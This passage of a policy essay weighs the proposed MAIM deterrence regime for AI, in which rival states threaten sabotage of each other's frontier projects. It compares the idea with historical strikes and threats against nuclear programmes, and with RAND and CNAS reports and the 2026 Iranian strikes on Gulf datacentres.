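All three countries whose programmes Israel attacked were much weaker than Israel and the United States combined. MAIM's proponents point to American policy towards China in the early 1960s as a better guide to how a government behaves when the target is a great power. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, reconstructed that policy in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

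President Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave danger. In July 1963 he instructed Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also looked at air strikes and at sabotage by teams from Taiwan.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack in 1964. He thought a few Chinese bombs would not much alter the balance of power, because the United States had so many more, and that an attack would delay China by a few years at best and do serious political damage. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack it without provocation. They left open a strike if a wider war broke out, and approached the Soviet ambassador about joint action,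 again without success. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

American intelligence would also have been a poor basis for choosing targets. In August 1964 analysts thought China was unlikely to test a bomb before the end of the year, because they believed it lacked enough fissile material. They expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium from a plant that the analysts had seen and did not think was ready. An attack on the suspected plutonium reactor would have left the uranium plant intact.

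China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1964, so the decision shows restraint towards a large country but not towards a nuclear-armed one. By 1969, China had a small nuclear arsenal. After border clashes between China and the Soviet Union that year, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never attacked. It may have seriously considered doing so, or it may only have wanted to frighten China into talks, which began that October.

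North Korea was protected mostly by its conventional forces. In May 1994 it began unloading about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs, from its reactor at Yongbyon. William Perry, the American defence secretary, had a plan to destroy the site from the air and was confident it would work. But North Korea could retaliate against Seoul, which was in range of its artillery. According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, American commanders expected a war to cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties within 90 days.

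While President Clinton's advisers were discussing reinforcements in June, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung would accept a freeze. The resulting agreement kept the Yongbyon reactor shut for about eight years. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Bombing Yongbyon might not have prevented the test either, because American intelligence already suspected in 1994 that North Korea had separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and did not know where it was.

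| Target | What it could do in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Little, since its army was fighting Iran | Israel attacked |
| Syria, 2007 | Fire missiles at Israeli cities | Israel attacked |
| Iran, 2025 | Fire missiles at Israel and American bases | Israel and the United States attacked |
| China, 1964 | Fight a large war in Asia, perhaps with Soviet help | The United States held back |
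| China, 1969 | Use a small nuclear arsenal | The Soviet Union held back |
| North Korea, 1994 | Shell Seoul and start a second Korean War | The United States negotiated |

Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and Syria and Iran could both have killed many people in retaliation. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied a larger set and found little sign that fear of retaliation deterred attackers, but few of the targets they considered had nuclear weapons at the time. No state has carried out a large attack on the nuclear facilities of a country that could answer with nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese AI project, or the reverse, would be roughly that kind of attack.

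### Whether a nuclear-armed state would carry out the threat

Iskander Rehman, who doubted that anyone would detect a recursion in time, made a broader case against MAIM with his RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). As Mazarr restates their objection to its credibility, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also seldom be good enough to justify starting a war.

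How many sites an attacker would have to hit depends on its goal. Hendrycks and Khoja focus on the few very large datacentres where a frontier project runs, and they expect sabotage to begin well short of missiles. Destroying the project would mean hitting fewer sites than destroying a country's capacity to start another, and the RAND figure applies only to the second goal. But a government that attacked the project alone would be relying on its rival not to requisition chips from elsewhere.

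Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could deter sabotage. They write that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders thinking of sabotaging an American project would have to consider that possibility, and a missile strike would be even more dangerous. They might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also sketch a policy in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects and would conceal how far those projects had advanced. They call this policy risky, but not obviously riskier than a regime of mutual sabotage without agreed red lines.

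Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by prevention, not retaliation. This answers an objection to the analogy with mutual assured destruction, but not the worry that the project's owner might retaliate. They address that worry partly by arguing that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the one acting coercively, and that sabotage in response can be proportionate self-defence. Other governments might accept that argument, but the victim of an attack almost certainly would not, and it would decide whether to escalate.

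Uncertainty over who carried out an attack would make retaliation less likely. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make attribution harder, because it could imitate another state's methods and coding style. But in a contest between two leading powers, each would suspect the other whatever the evidence. A third state could exploit that by sabotaging one of them and letting it blame the other. A government might play down an unexplained software failure, as Syria played down the loss of its reactor, but it could hardly do the same with a burning datacentre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

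### Whether stopping costs as much as being attacked

Rehman and his colleagues also doubt that a credible threat would change a developer's mind. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting AI development "would entail essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack. Because the state loses its programme either way, it might as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike.

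A simple comparison shows when this holds. Let B be the value of the work that a developer may keep if it stops at the red line, and V the additional prize if it crosses the line and succeeds. Let q be its chance of finishing before anyone stops it, and suppose that if someone does stop it, it loses everything. A developer that goes by expected value stays below the line only if

B > q × (B + V), or equivalently B/V > q/(1 − q).

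If stopping means giving up the whole programme, B is zero and the threat of sabotage achieves nothing, as the RAND paper argues. If the prize is worth twice as much as the permitted work, the threat works as long as the developer puts its chance of getting through at less than one in three. If the prize is worth ten times as much, that chance must be below 9%.

The objection is therefore strong against a demand to stop developing AI and weaker against a line drawn only at recursion. A developer that stayed below that line could keep selling products and improving its models with people in charge, and would risk losing all of that by crossing it. Iran's choices fit the same pattern. Under the JCPOA it kept about 5,000 centrifuges running, so it had something to lose. In 2025 the United States demanded that it give up enrichment entirely, which was most of what bombing could take from it,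 and Iran refused.

But a narrow line lets a developer get closer to recursion, which raises its chance q of finishing before a rival can react. Moving the line back reduces q but also reduces B, because it forbids more ordinary work. Abecassis, who wants a line as early as the concentration of chips, also argues that sabotage would not harm a determined rival enough to deter it. A state could increase the harm by threatening assets unrelated to AI, the highest step on MAIM's ladder, but that would also make a general war more likely.

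Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that will not be deterred. Threats tied to recursion would push it towards safer methods, and the cost of defending its datacentres would slow its research. If it ignored several smaller acts of sabotage, its rivals would at least know what it intended. This aim is more modest than preventing superintelligence and easier to justify. But the argument assumes that the sabotaged state will read each step as a measured warning, whereas Iran responded to the sabotage at Natanz by enriching uranium to 60%.

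### When leaders would choose to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war unlikely in absolute terms in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and not recursion as such. They judge that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from getting one.

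The nuclear record supports this view. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, and its attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran kept it the only nuclear power in the region. In 1964 the United States considered a strike on China's nuclear program to keep the group of nuclear states from growing. When the United States alone had the bomb, the Soviet Union spied on American plants and built its own rather than attacking them. Iran and Iraq attacked each other's reactors in the 1980s when neither had a bomb, but they were already at war.

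MAIM requires an attack in which the state that is behind stops the one that is ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Theft is the more attractive choice as long as it remains possible. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal a current American model. The comment under their article treats such theft as a mild form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap.

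Stealing a model's weights has no close equivalent among the attacks on nuclear programmes. Soviet spies took bomb designs but could not take the plutonium, whereas stolen weights are the finished product. A thief with few chips would still run fewer copies of the model and make slower progress. If the danger is that nobody can control a recursion, theft also increases that danger by giving a second government the means to start one.

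Burdette and Demelash argue that leaders' beliefs would matter more than the military balance. The newsletter Import AI quotes their conclusion that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first.

Suppose leaders consider war with a rival as bad as being dominated by it. They think the rival's project has a 30% chance of leading to domination, and that an attack has a 50% chance of preventing that. An attack would then cut the chance of domination from 30% to 15%, so it looks worthwhile only if the risk of starting a war is below 15%. Leaders who were certain the project would lead to domination would accept a risk of war of up to 50%.

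MAIM's threat becomes credible only when governments believe that recursion leads to dominance, but that belief also makes them more willing to carry out an attack, or to attack early on weak evidence. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who writes Import AI, describes a related problem for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, but keeping leaders uninformed in the hope that powerful machines will bring stability is hardly a policy.

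Governments did not appear to hold such beliefs when Mazarr wrote. He reports that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which deploying AI matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, the absence of such beliefs made a preventive attack unlikely and MAIM a weak deterrent.

### Datacentres as targets in 2026

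Wildeford and Delaney had described missile strikes on datacentres as unacceptable in the existing order. Iran carried out such strikes in March 2026, in response to the American and Israeli attack the month before. Kollars (2026) reports in *Data Center Warfare* that Iran's missiles and drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities, along with American bases and other civilian infrastructure. The Amazon sites were in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

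These attacks show that conventional weapons can reach large datacentres and put them out of service. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* says, without giving details, that they also knocked some American military capabilities offline. Even if that is true, Iran was hitting cloud services, whose customers can protect themselves by keeping copies in another region. Nobody has reported that the attacks interrupted the development of a frontier model. The strikes took place during a war, against sites in two Gulf states that have no nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of what the United States or China would do to the other in peacetime.

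Kollars expects the new "digital megacampuses" to become strategic targets, and the growth of datacentre hubs to affect defence planning, particularly in Asia and the Pacific. Military planners would then have a reason unrelated to recursion to study how to attack these sites. A developer that detected such preparations could not easily tell whether they were for a future war over Taiwan or for enforcing a red line on AI.

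*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines what each superpower might do if AGI were imminent or already existed, including whether to attack the other's AI projects. CNAS, a think tank with close ties to past American administrations, published it on 27 August 2026, five months after the Gulf strikes. Stokes had worked on national security under President Obama.

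Stokes's options resemble the MAIM ladder. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him on how a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to TechRadar, he called missile and bomb strikes the final and most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. Such strikes could be preventive, coming before China had built AGI.

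Stokes advised the American government to rehearse the decision in an exercise, so that officials could see when and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project, though the headlines made this sound like a plan. He also recommended better tracking of the inputs to AGI and of performance thresholds, talks with China, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China developed it first. At an event a week later, he said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start determining what intelligence would justify extreme measures. Bush faced that question over the Syrian reactor and declined to bomb it on the evidence he had.

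Parts of his own analysis weaken the case for force. He argues that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. Leaders who agreed would think domination less likely and so accept less risk of war to prevent it. He also allows that AGI may emerge too gradually for anyone to observe the moment it arrives, in which case leaders might not know when to attack.

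William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called striking Chinese datacentres because of how China might use them in future "the height of recklessness". *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, likened talk of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It stressed that China and the United States are both nuclear powers, and warned that people who hold such ideas could carry them into official policy. It also argued that the global digital order would collapse if a government could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grid a strategic threat.

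MAIM's advocates want rivals to know about the danger of sabotage and hold back because of it. The editorial called for open international cooperation and said that China would not let the plan succeed, but it did not suggest that China should slow its AI work. A newspaper's first reaction to a think tank report is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an official American threat.
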